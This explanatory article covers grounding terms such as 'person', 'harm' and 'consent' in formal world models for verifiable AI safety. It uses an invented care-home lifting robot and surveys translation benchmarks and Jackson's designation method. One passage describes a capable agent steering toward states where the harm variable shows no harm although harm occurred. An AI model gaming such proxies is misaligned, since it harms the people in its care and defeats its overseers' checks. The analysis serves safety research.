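# Grounding everyday words such as "person", "harm" and "consent" in the variables of a formal world model

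## The task: tying the words of a clear rule to a model

In the formal verification of AI systems, grounding a word in a safety rule means specifying which condition in a mathematical model the word stands for. Formal verification establishes facts about a system by proof instead of by trial. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers, operating-system kernels and chips, where the rules mostly concern quantities that the designers already know how to measure. A machine that works among people also needs rules that use words such as "person", "harm" and "consent". Nobody measures harm the way a pilot measures altitude, so somebody has to decide which measurements count as harm before a proof about it can mean anything.

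### A guarantee about a model

The problem comes up most plainly in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). They want AI systems in dangerous roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they doubt that testing can achieve this, because it reveals only the failures testers happen to find. Their alternative has three components. A *world model* describes the system's surroundings mathematically, including which states can follow each action. A *safety specification* states formally what the system must or must not bring about. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

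The paper's appendix gives these components exact types. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets the modeller leave open what nobody can predict, such as how a human will react, but the verifier then has to check every possibility in the set. A policy π, the system's way of choosing actions, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over actions. The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible set. Both arguments of ψ are mathematical objects, so the care home or hospital where the system will run can affect the result only through m.

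Dalrymple and colleagues include m because many of the rules people want concern outcomes. Without m, one could still verify the system's outputs, for instance that a robot never commands more than a certain motor torque, but a torque limit does not determine whether somebody gets hurt.

Critics have attacked this dependence. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbol systems and not to the world. For example, engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure in the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be right without being exact. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, and it does, then a guarantee that rests on this prediction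 holds. The model must allow a range of possibilities wide enough to include what really happens (a "sound overapproximation"), and a runtime monitor can hand control to a more cautious backup when observations leave that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to bound the remaining risk of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that lower bound is only about 37%.

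All of this concerns prediction, and a perfect predictor would end the dispute. It would not tell anyone what counts as harm. A formula from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keeps the two matters apart. Slightly simplified, the probability of harm from taking action a in state s is

> P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(harm | s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

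P(s′ | s, a) is the world model's prediction, and P(harm | s′) expresses the meaning of "harm" in numerical form. Suppose that lifting a patient leaves their skin unmarked with probability 0.3, red with probability 0.5 and bruised with probability 0.2. If only a bruise counts as harm, the risk is 0.2. If redness counts too, the risk is 0.7, although the world model has not changed. Bengio and colleagues, whose own results concern the verifier, assume that somebody has already specified harm, possibly in natural language, and they treat any ambiguity in it as one more thing the system is uncertain about.

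The model must also be able to express a word's meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model detailed enough to state the specification in. They would even let "harm" depend on things that nobody observes, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome, but then the model has to contain a variable for that judgement. In their sketch of a household robot, the specification includes that no harm comes to humans, but the world model lists only home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot. It doesn't include human bodies, so nobody could verify the "no harm" part of the specification against it. The omission is understandable, since the sketch is only a few lines long and they call "harm" a vague predicate elsewhere in the paper.

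Learned models can have the same gap without anyone noticing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting a system's reward but differ in a variable the system needs to choose safely. If two situations agree on every variable in a model, then every condition on those variables gives the same answer for both. For example, if no variable tracks pain, a painful grip and a painless grip of equal force are the same state in the model, and no definition of "harmful" based on its variables can separate them.

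Making proofs easier to produce will not help tie a rule's words to a model. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out the plans of a British government programme that builds tools for world models, specifications and proofs. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to the *Funded projects* page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proving. Trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit.

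### States, predicates and labels

A *state variable* is a quantity whose value the world model tracks, and a state is one complete assignment of values to these variables. A *predicate* is a formal term that is true or false of things in a state. A *labelling function* maps each state to the set of predicates that hold in it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) presents the textbook definition of a transition system for roboticists, which includes a labelling function along with the states, the actions and the possible moves between states.

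*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) illustrates labelling with a robot on an office floor. The robot has the label {lab, charger, wifi} at its charging station, {lab, wifi} after it drives off, then {kitchen, wifi}, and so on. A temporal logic specification is a formula about this sequence of labels, so two trips with the same sequence either both satisfy the formula or both violate it, even if they differ in other ways.

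Tumova and colleagues give "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example of a statement that could serve as a label. A three-state model can illustrate this with a single state variable, the distance from the robot to the nearest human. The predicate SafeDistance holds when that distance is at least some threshold.

| State | Distance | Label if the threshold is 0.5 m | Label if the threshold is 0.3 m |
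| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| far | 2.0 m | {SafeDistance} | {SafeDistance} |
| near | 0.4 m | { } | {SafeDistance} |
| touching | 0 m | { } | { } |

Suppose the specification is "always SafeDistance", where "always" is the temporal operator that requires a condition to hold at every point of the sequence. The robot drives up to somebody and backs off again. This violates the specification if the threshold is 0.5 m, but not if it is 0.3 m. The robot's movements, the world model and the formula are the same in both cases, and only the labelling function differs.

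Tumova and colleagues also describe robustness, a measure of how well a path satisfies a formula. For this formula, robustness is the shortest distance along the path minus the threshold, which gives −0.1 m for the stricter threshold and +0.1 m for the looser one. Both numbers are correct, but they have no bearing on whether half a metre is a safe distance from a frail person with a walking stick.

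Another problem with the 0.5 m column is that it gives "near" and "touching" the same empty label. No formula over this one predicate can therefore permit a close pass while forbidding a collision, even though the world model distinguishes the two states.

### A rule for a care-home robot

The following case is invented. A care home uses a robot to lift residents, and the home's safety rule is: "The robot must never make harmful contact with a person who has not consented to it." As English this is clear enough, and a new nurse would not ask for a translation. Its logical form is not hard to write down either:

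> Always, for every body b and every contact c: if Person(b) and Contact(c, b) and Harmful(c, b), then Consented(b, c).

The robot violates the rule if, at some moment, all three conditions in the "if" part hold for some body and contact but Consented does not. When the model contains finitely many bodies and contacts, an engineer can write the formula as a list of conditionals, one for each body-contact pair, and give the list to standard verification software.

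That settles the rule's form, and Contact is nearly settled too, since a force reading above zero will do for most purposes. Person, Harmful and Consented are still only names. An engineer could replace them with F, G and H and the verifier would work the same way, because it has no access to the words' English meanings.

Researchers face this task when they translate English instructions into temporal logic. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe conditions with placeholders, translation finds the logical structure, and grounding ties each placeholder to something in the system. For example, an order to find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping becomes "eventually prop1, and after that eventually prop2", which the paper calls "logically coherent but semantically useless". The software then grounds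 the formula by choosing from the system's own list of predicates and objects, so that "bookbag" becomes the stored object *backpack*. In the paper's experiments, the grounded formulas scored 95.5% for logical equivalence with the correct ones.

Grounding has the same sense in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), where it means replacing an abstract proposition with one of the named conditions of a scenario. Both works presuppose that the right entry is already on the list. For a bookbag that is reasonable. The care robot's list has no entry for harm, and somebody has to construct one from the variables that the model does have:

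| State variable | Possible values | In the incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector score for "human" | 0 to 1 | left open |
| Contact force | newtons (N) | 90 N |
| Body region | forearm, shoulder, trunk and so on | forearm |
| Tissue state | none, red, bruise, open | bruise, the next day |
| Recorded reply | yes, no, no reply | yes, to being lifted |
| Minutes since the reply | a number | 40 |
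| Flag for decision-making capacity | set or not set | left open |

At 9:00 a resident says yes to being lifted. At 9:40 the robot grips her forearm with a force of 90 N, about the weight of nine kilograms, while lifting her. She has a bruise the next day.

Whether the robot violated the rule depends on how we define the empty predicates Harmful and Consented. The contact left a bruise, so it was Harmful if the word means leading to a bruise or an open wound, but not if it means exceeding 100 N of force. Consented might require a yes within the past hour, which the robot had, or a yes to being held by the forearm, which it did not have. Each of these candidate groundings is a *reading* of the word. The readings combine in four ways, and the robot violated the rule in only one of them, where a bruise counts as harm and consent must cover the grip itself.

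Even that verdict depends on the detector score. If the resident lay half under a blanket and her score fell below the threshold for Person, the robot complied under all four combinations, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. For the same reason, the rule would be trivial to prove if Person were false of everything.

Some of the variables are records of a fact rather than the fact itself. The robot logged a yes, for example, but the resident may have misheard the question. Bengio and colleagues describe how a capable agent could exploit the gap between record and fact by steering towards unusual states in which the harm variable registers no harm although harm has occurred. A poor choice of variable can therefore change what the system does, as well as how an auditor describes it afterwards.

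Grounding the rule takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Somebody first has to find the ambiguities that arise in translating the sentence into variables. They then have to write a binding for each word, which states explicitly what condition on the variables the word stands for. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none to a complete encoding of human wants, and they cite existing formal definitions of harm, but "person", "harm" and "consent" each need work of their own. Once the bindings are written, one can test them on the people who use the words, here the residents, their families and the staff. Where those people disagree, somebody needs the authority to decide. When engineers later replace the model with a finer one, perhaps one that does track pain, they have to carry the agreed meanings over to variables that the old model lacked.

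## How a clear sentence becomes ambiguous again

The care home's rule is clear in English, but it becomes ambiguous when an engineer looks for state variables to represent "person", "harmful" and "consented". Several choices fit the sentence equally well, and others that should be available are missing from the model.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines the meaning of an informal rule as the set of behaviours its user intends. A formula is *sound* if the user intends every behaviour it allows, *complete* if it allows every behaviour the user intends, and correct if it is both. A formal language is *adequate* for the rule if it contains at least one correct formula. In the care home, the language consists of the logic plus the list of state variables. This list may lack the variables a correct formula needs, or it may allow many candidate formulas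 when the English sentence doesn't show which is correct.

### Six sources of ambiguity

Suppose the resident complains that the grip at 9:40 hurt. Most people count pain as part of harm, but the care-home model does not track pain, so the language is not adequate. In practice the engineer will use contact force or the state of the skin as a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity used in place of what the word means. If the proxy is bruising, a painless bruise counts as harm, but a painful grip that leaves no mark does not.

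More than one variable may be a reasonable match for a word. "Harmful" could be defined by contact force or by tissue state, and with a force limit of 100 N, the two definitions give opposite results for the incident. The variables also become known at different times. The robot can check the force while it grips, but by the time a bruise shows, it is too late to let go. The choice matters because force and bruising are different quantities. It is harmless when two variable names refer to the same quantity, as in an example from *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), where an automatic grader rejected a formula about "rotational_speed" because the answer key called the variable "rpm".

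Force is also continuous, while "harmful" in the rule is either true or false, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn remarks about a tug-of-war tournament into program code. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. In their program, strength follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and laziness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about 31% of players are pretty strong and 10% are real slackers. Wong and colleagues call the choice of a similar threshold arbitrary, with no "correct" answer. The choice matters little in a tug-of-war story, but the care robot's grip of 90 N counts as harmful if the cut-off is 80 N and not if it is 100 N.

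A model can be too coarse for a word. The variable for tissue state has four values, so a bruise the size of a coin and a bruise from wrist to elbow are the same state. A model can also be too fine. For a nurse, lifting somebody is one contact, but a force sensor that takes a thousand readings a second may show zero for a few milliseconds while the robot adjusts its grip. It is then unclear whether the robot made two contacts and whether the resident's yes covers both. This question didn't arise when the rule was in English, but the engineer has to answer it by deciding how long a gap must last before it ends a contact.

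Another ambiguity comes from confusing the state of the world with a sensor's report of it. "Person" in the rule refers to the resident, while the detector score is a number that software computes from a camera image. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine rover with the rule "always, if person, then hold still", where "person" is a sensor reading. A proof of this rule shows that the rover stops whenever its sensor reports somebody, but not that it stops for a miner behind a pillar whom the sensor misses. A world model can have separate variables for who is there and what the detector reports, linked by an error rate. The mistake is to use one word for both, as operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in effect did when they treated a valve's indicator light as the state of the valve.

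Finally, some words depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the resident was sliding out of her chair at 9:40, the grip that bruised her may also have prevented a broken hip, and many people would then say that it did her no harm overall. A labelling function that looks only at the actual state cannot make this comparison, because the record of the morning doesn't include what would have happened without the grip. The engineer has to run the world model a second time from the same starting point and decide what the robot does in that run. It could do nothing, grip more gently or leave the lift to a nurse, and each choice gives "harmful" a different meaning.

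### Thirty-six specifications from one sentence

A sentence's possible readings multiply when several of its words are ambiguous. The table gives three readings of "person", four of "harmful" and three of "consented". To get definite verdicts, we assume that the detector score at 9:40 was 0.72 because a blanket covered the resident's legs. This score and all the cut-offs are invented.

| Label | Reading | True in the incident? |
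| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | Person: detector score of at least 0.5 | yes |
| P2 | Person: detector score of at least 0.9 | no |
| P3 | Person: a human being, whatever the score | yes |
| H1 | Harmful: contact force above 100 N | no |
| H2 | Harmful: contact force above 80 N | yes |
| H3 | Harmful: bruise or open wound within a day | yes |
| H4 | Harmful: skin in a worse state a day later than if a nurse had done the lift | depends on the nurse |
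| C1 | Consented: a yes to being lifted in the past hour | yes |
| C2 | Consented: a yes to being lifted in the past 30 minutes | no |
| C3 | Consented: a yes in the past hour to a grip on the forearm | no |

P3 requires an extra variable in the model for who is really there, and H4 requires the second run. With those additions, an engineer can combine the readings in 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 ways. Every combination has the same logical form and is a fair rendering of the same English sentence. No two are equivalent, because for any pair we can describe an incident that violates only one of them.

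The robot violates a specification when the specification's readings make Person and Harmful true and Consented false. Two readings of Person are true in the incident (P1 and P3), and two readings of Consented are false (C2 and C3). H2 and H3 are true, and so is H4 if a nurse would have left no bruise. In that case the robot violated 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of the 36 specifications. If a nurse's grip would have bruised her just as badly, it violated 8. The robot's makers could therefore point to at least 24 specifications that it complied with, without disputing any facts about the morning.

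The number of violations depends on facts that seem irrelevant. Without the blanket, the detector score might have been 0.95. P2 would then be true too, and the number of violations would rise from 12 to 18, or from 8 to 12, even though the grip and the bruise would be the same. The total number of versions also grows quickly as words and readings are added. A fourth reading of Consented that considers the flag for decision-making capacity would bring the total to 48, and a rule with ten such words and three readings of each would have 59,049 versions.

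Requiring the robot to satisfy all 36 combinations of readings at once would make the rule too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The robot would have to treat a body as a person if any reading does, treat a contact as harmful if any reading does, and assume consent only if all three readings agree. This would have ruled out the grip at 9:40, but it would also rule out an 85 N grip to catch a falling resident who last said yes 40 minutes ago, so the robot could obey the rule by letting her fall. It would still allow a painful 70 N grip that leaves no mark, because none of the ten readings includes pain.

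### What translation software gets wrong

Experiments on software that translates English into temporal logic give some evidence of how hard this mapping is. English and colleagues give the example instruction "Eventually pick up the package from room A". Lifting replaces the action with a placeholder, which leaves "Eventually prop1", and translation turns that into a formula that applies the temporal operator "eventually" to prop1. In the last step, grounding, the software looks up prop1 in the system's *signature*, its list of types, predicates and named objects. This signature has the types *room* and *object*, the predicate *pick_up*, which takes an object and a room, and the names *package1* and *roomA*, so prop1 becomes *pick_up(package1, roomA)*.

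An evaluation that checks only lifted formulas cannot detect a failure in the last step. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* introduced VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that measures the steps separately. It has three invented settings (a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights), each with more than 7,000 examples. To make an example, a program draws conditions at random from the setting's list and puts them into one of 43 templates. The template yields a formula, an English sentence, one sequence of events that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The English wording deliberately differs from the official names. In one warehouse sentence, *wine_glass* appears as "the glass for alcoholic beverage" and *bench* as "the long chair".

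The best pipeline used NL2TL, an earlier system built on a small trained translation model. NL2TL produced the right lifted formula 100% of the time in all three settings when given correctly lifted sentences. When the pipeline also had to lift and ground, its accuracy fell to 60.1% for traffic lights, 54.4% for search and rescue and 46.2% for the warehouse.

The real fall in the warehouse may be steeper. The best language model tested there grounded all the phrases of a sentence correctly in only 13% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with 46.2% of whole formulas being right. The paper also describes the 46.2% as the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both sample sequences. A wrongly grounded formula can sometimes pass that test, for instance when the wrong condition is one of several joined by "or".

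English and colleagues built GinSign to repair the grounding step. It first chooses a predicate, then fills in that predicate's arguments, considering only names of the right type. The warehouse has five predicates, 80 items and two locations. A program that chose among all complete conditions at once would have 322 options, 160 of them for *deliver* alone. GinSign starts with only the five predicates. If it chooses *deliver*, which takes an item and a location, it then chooses one of the 80 items and one of the two locations. It can never propose a location as the thing to be delivered or an item as the destination.

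A small language model makes each choice from a list of candidates in its input, so it can work with a new list without retraining. It receives at most 20 candidates at a time, and the winners of each batch go into another round. On warehouse names withheld from training, it picked the right argument 94.2% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 66.7%.

English and colleagues compared complete systems on VLTL-Bench, including Lang2LTL, a 2023 system that grounds a phrase by finding the stored name with the most similar numerical representation. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of formulas with the right logic, and the second is the percentage that were also grounded correctly.

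| System | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL2TL | 98.7 / 60.1 | 95.0 / 54.4 | 99.0 / 46.2 |
| Lang2LTL | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 59.0 | 100 / 38.8 |
| GinSign | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 93.4 | 100 / 95.0 |

In Lang2LTL's warehouse result, the clearest case of the problem, every formula had the right logic, but more than six in ten referred to the wrong things.

Even a perfect score in this table would show only that software can find the entries the designers chose, not that they chose well. The signatures treat "person" differently in each setting. In the traffic setting, Person is a type that includes pedestrians, jaywalkers and cyclists. In search and rescue, it has 14 members, such as *injured_civilian* and *safe_hostile*. In the warehouse, *person* is an item, on the same list as *pizza* and *potted_plant*, so delivering a person to the loading dock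 is a well-formed task. A system that grounds "person" in this warehouse entry gets full marks.

There are also limits on how far these results generalize. The program writes each English sentence from a formula, so the correct answer is fixed before the question is written. The vocabularies are fixed and contain at most seven predicates. The general-purpose language models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

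### Newer tests

Later results on where the errors lie are more mixed. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, gave language models a requirement and a definition of every condition they could use. GPT-4o, with five worked examples, got 14.7% of the formulas right. The models failed mainly at grounding. They used names that did not match the definitions or invented new ones. Quansah and Bonnah's own trained system got 27.8% right, and 19.3% without the definitions. But when they checked 100 of its errors by hand, most were logical. In 41%, an operator covered the wrong part of the formula, and 28% used the wrong temporal operator. Conditions were wrong, missing or invented in 17%, and 9% failed to use the definitions in other ways.

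Ye and colleagues studied signal temporal logic, in which conditions are inequalities about measured quantities and the temporal operators have time limits. This is closer to the care robot's situation, because the translator has to get numbers and units right. They analysed 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and found these kinds of error, which can occur together:

| Error | Share of wrong answers |
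| --- | --- |
| Wrong temporal operator | 40.0% |
| Wrong number or unit conversion | 34.7% |
| Wrong or ambiguous signal name | 34.7% |

Errors of logic and errors of grounding overlap here. One requirement began "If the current surges past 75 amperes". The answer key has the condition "current above 75", while GPT-5.4 wrote that the current *rises* above 75, which is true only at the moment of crossing. Ye and colleagues class this as an error in a temporal operator, but it is also a mistake about what "surges past" refers to. In the care home, a similar choice would determine whether a grip is harmful only at the instant it passes the force limit or for as long as it stays above the limit. Grounding errors cannot explain most of GPT-5.4's failures on this benchmark. It got 22% of the English requirements fully right, and only 24% when the graders ignored signal names and numbers and checked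 only the formula's structure.

The most recent test, from Schön and colleagues in November 2026, used current models. Their mine rover has a fixed list of 36 conditions, and its commands combine 11 known patterns. Claude Opus 5.5 translated 97.2% of 599 commands correctly, and GPT-6 Astra translated 96.2%. In another of their tests, the only conditions were five colours, but the formulas nested temporal operators in unusual ways. The same two models scored 74.0% and 73.3% on that test.

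Results from VLTL-Bench and older general-purpose models fit the claim that translation fails at grounding and not at logic, but the claim isn't true in general. Once somebody has written a short list of conditions, current models seldom pick the wrong one, and they have more trouble with deeply nested logic. The care home's rule has simple logic, but nobody has written such a list for it.

Schön and colleagues prove that a translator's accuracy cannot exceed the probability that the intended formula is among those it can produce. If the care home wants to forbid painful grips but the world model has no variable for pain, that probability is zero, and a better translator will not raise it.

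### Why "harm" has no answer key

We can say that a translator scored 95% only if we have the right answers. The designers had the right answer for "bookbag" because the stored object *backpack* was in the signature from the start. Even without a benchmark, whoever gave the order could point at the bag. In general, no such answer key exists. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing software requirements, acknowledges that nobody can fully evaluate whether a formula has the right meaning, because there is no authoritative standard.

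Answer keys can be wrong even for ordinary engineering requirements. One requirement in Ye and colleagues' benchmark is that a robot arm must stay within 5 cm of a target point, but the key confines the arm to a box that extends only 5 mm from the target in each direction. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified computer code, found 21 problems whose official specification misinterpreted the English description. Keys can also be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.7's formulas matched the key for 26% of the English requirements in Ye and colleagues' test, but human judges who considered what the formulas meant accepted 53% of a sample of 100.

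People can correct such mistakes because they agree about what a radius of 5 cm is. They have no comparable agreement about whether a 90 N grip that bruises a resident's forearm is harmful. The definition of a correct formula in *Contrapuntal Languages* depends on the user having an intended meaning, which for ambiguous text is the reading the user has in mind. The manager who wrote the care home's rule may not have thought about bruises that a nurse would also have caused. Her residents and their families may have concepts of harm that differ from hers and from one another's. If so, the set of intended behaviours is undefined in exactly the cases where the 36 specifications differ, and no formula can be shown to match it.

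Automatic checks do not help choose among the 36 specifications. Quansah and Bonnah's system rejects any formula that contradicts itself or forbids nothing, but 71.6% of its wrong formulas passed both tests. All 36 specifications would also pass.

Asking the user is more promising. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) argue that the text of a requirement often contains too little information to determine a formula, so a better translator cannot recover what is missing. Their system translates each formula back into plain English, shows it to the user and revises the formula until the user accepts it. In one example, the user wanted a blind to stay closed for five minutes, but the English version showed that the formula only required it to be closed at some point during those five minutes. On 500 requirements written by experts, this procedure raised the accuracy of strong models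 from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%.

Such a system could help the care-home manager if it showed her "contact force above 100 N", because she could object that bruises matter too. But if the formula still contains the bare predicate Harmful, the system can only show her that the robot must never make harmful contact without consent. She will accept this because it is her own sentence. Her answer can't confirm that the formula captures what she means by "harmful" until somebody replaces the predicate's name with an explicit condition.

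## Writing the binding: recognition rules, classifiers and weighted readings

An engineer can replace the bare predicate Harmful with an explicit condition in three ways: by writing down how to recognize harm, training a classifier on examples, or keeping several readings of the word and giving each a weight. Different words suit different methods, and one rule may need all three.

### Designation and definition

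Written recognition rules come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) argues that every term in a requirement should have either a designation or a definition. A *designation* ties a formal term directly to something people can observe, using an informal sentence called a *recognition rule*. A term with a designation is a *ground term*. A *definition* builds a new term from terms that already have meanings. For family relationships, the ground terms "male", "female" and "parent" are enough, because "uncle", "niece" and "second cousin" can all be defined from them.

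Recognition rules need careful wording. If the rule for Mother(x, y) is "x is the mother of y", a reader can't tell whether it includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Natural mother" leaves it unclear whether surrogate mothers count. "Genetic mother" settles these cases, though it would fail if genetic engineering ever let a child inherit from several mothers. Jackson accepts this because a rule only has to be good enough for the world as it will be during the system's working life. For example, "b is a bird" may be precise enough for software in a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

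Some everyday nouns make poor ground terms however carefully one words the rule. Airline staff talk about flights constantly, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson therefore designates planes, take-offs and landings, which are easy to tell apart, and defines a *trip* as a take-off and the next landing by the same plane. A trip doesn't cover everything people mean by a flight, but two people who count trips will get the same number. "Harm" has the same problem as "flight". Nurses use the word without trouble, but they might disagree about whether a bruise that spreads overnight is one harm or two, so it is safer to start from contacts, forces and marks on the skin.

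A definition is only an abbreviation, so any statement that uses one can be rewritten without it. Jackson shows why this matters with the example of a widget warehouse. He designates stock movements (so many widgets arrive or leave at a certain time) and defines the *expected stock* as the sum of all movements so far. If 100 widgets arrive and 30 leave, the expected stock is 70. Counting the widgets on the shelves cannot refute this figure, because it is arithmetic on the list of movements. The *actual stock*, the number of widgets in the warehouse, needs its own designation before one can assert that it equals the expected stock. That assertion is a claim about the world, and theft could make it false.

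The same choice arises in the care home. If an engineer defines Harmful as a force above 100 N, the 90 N grip was harmless by definition, and the resident's bruise can't count as evidence against that. The engineer could instead designate bruises separately and assert that a grip bruises a resident exactly when its force exceeds 100 N. This assertion belongs in the world model, and the bruise at 9:40 refutes it, showing that the 100 N threshold is wrong.

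Jackson blames a missing designation for part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was supposed to show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut, but it actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A summary of the accident by the Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy. The care robot could have the same fault if a variable called GripReleased recorded the command to open the gripper, because the resident's arm is free only if the fingers actually moved.

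Readers rarely catch such mistakes on their own. Jackson argues that without a designation, they guess a term's meaning from its name, and when a statement looks false, they adjust the guess instead of challenging the statement.

### A glossary for the care-home rule

The following glossary applies this discipline to the care home's rule. Its wording and numbers are invented.

| Term | Kind | Rule |
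| --- | --- | --- |
| Human(b) | designated | b is a living human being |
| Contact(c, b) | designated | in event c, part of the robot presses on b or on b's clothing |
| NewMark(c, b) | designated | a nurse who examines b within 24 hours of c finds a bruise or open wound where the robot pressed, and it was absent before c |
| Yes(b, q, t) | designated | at time t, b answers request q with a spoken yes or a nod, and a member of staff witnesses it |
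| Names(q, c) | designated | the wording of q mentions both the action and the body part involved in c |
| Person(b) | defined | Human(b) |
| Harmful(c, b) | defined | NewMark(c, b) |
| Consented(b, c) | defined | for some q and t: Yes(b, q, t) and Names(q, c), with t at most 60 minutes before c |

The robot violated the rule under this glossary. The resident is human, the nurse found a new bruise, and the yes at 9:00 was to being lifted, with no mention of her forearm. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can point to the line they reject. A family member might object to the 60 minutes, or a nurse might say that "where the robot pressed" is too narrow because bruises spread. The glossary is only a first draft, since it ignores pain and accepts a yes from someone who did not understand the question.

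NewMark refers to something that the robot cannot sense during the lift. Jackson allows this because he separates three descriptions. The requirement R states what should be true in the surroundings, the specification S states what the machine does at its own sensors and motors, and the environment assertion E states what is true of the surroundings regardless of the machine. (His "specification" is narrower than a safety specification, which corresponds to R.) The developer has to show that R follows from E and S. In the care home, R could be that no lift leaves a new mark, S that the gripper never presses harder than 60 N, and E that forces up to 60 N leave no marks. If a resident takes blood thinners and bruises at 40 N, E is false, so a lift can bruise her even though the derivation is valid and the gripper satisfies S.

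Sometimes no machine can satisfy R. Jackson imagines a lift that must cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The rule is easy to formalize, but ordinary lifts cannot detect who pressed which button. A rule that a robot must let go when its grip hurts someone has the same problem, unless pain is reliably accompanied by something the robot can sense, such as a cry or a flinch.

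### The limit that recognition puts on proof

However good the recognition rules are, some cases will be hard to classify. Jackson concludes that a claim about a system meeting its requirements cannot be more accurate than the mapping between the formal terms and the world. An inequality makes this concrete:

> P(real violation) ≤ P(violation in the formal terms) + P(real violation that the formal terms miss)

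Suppose a verifier proves that the first term on the right is at most 0.0001 per lift, while nurses overlook a new mark after an unconsented grip in 0.002 of lifts. The best available bound on real violations is the sum, 0.0021 per lift. Proving that the first term is zero would lower this bound only to 0.002.

An error weakens a safety guarantee only if it makes the robot's behaviour look safer than it was. If a nurse records an old bruise as new, the robot appears to have done more harm than it did, and the guarantee still holds. The writer of a glossary can therefore choose rules that err on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions "conservative", meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the care home, the safe side differs from word to word. Doubtful marks should count as Harmful, but a doubtful nod should not count as Consented, because Consented excuses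 the robot. As a result, the robot will refuse some lifts that would have been fine.

Designation is the right method when competent people can apply the recognition rule, agree on the results, and say what they are looking for. With many visual concepts, people agree on the results but can't say what they are looking for.

### Classifiers used as predicates

Anyone can see whether a robot is breaking the rule "Do not point a knife at a human", but nobody can write that condition as a formula about pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposed using a second neural network, called a *specification network*, to represent the concept in the property that a verifier checks. One could then use an existing verification tool to prove, for example, that the robot's controller slows the arm for every camera image that the specification network classifies as containing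 a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues place this arrangement on their scale of safety specifications. Level 0 has no specification, at Level 1 human judges rely on their intuitions, and at Level 2 an opaque AI system interprets a rule written in natural language. The remaining levels follow, with invented examples from the care home.

| Level | Kind of specification | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
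| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Contact force never exceeds 100 N |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks beneath it that bind certain human concepts to physical states | The whole rule, with a trained network for Person |
| 5 | Composed of parts that AI writes and humans audit | An AI-written definition of Harmful in fifty readable clauses |
| 6 | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalize | Experts write out everything that can harm a resident |
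| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | No separate rule about contact is needed |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, so Level 4 is above Level 3 even though nobody can read the networks. A force limit is easy to check but covers very little of what the care home's rule is about.

Level 4 also leaves less to a network than Level 2, where the AI system determines what the whole sentence requires. At Level 4, "if", "and" and "then" have their usual logical meanings, and a network determines only whether a predicate such as Person holds. The networks are "uninterpreted", meaning the verifier takes their outputs as given and doesn't examine why they classify a body as a person.

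Training a classifier still requires a recognition rule, because the people who label the training images have to know, for example, whether a resident's reflection in a mirror counts as a person. An engineer can therefore designate Human(b) first and then train a network to predict it.

### Robots that learn or infer their predicates

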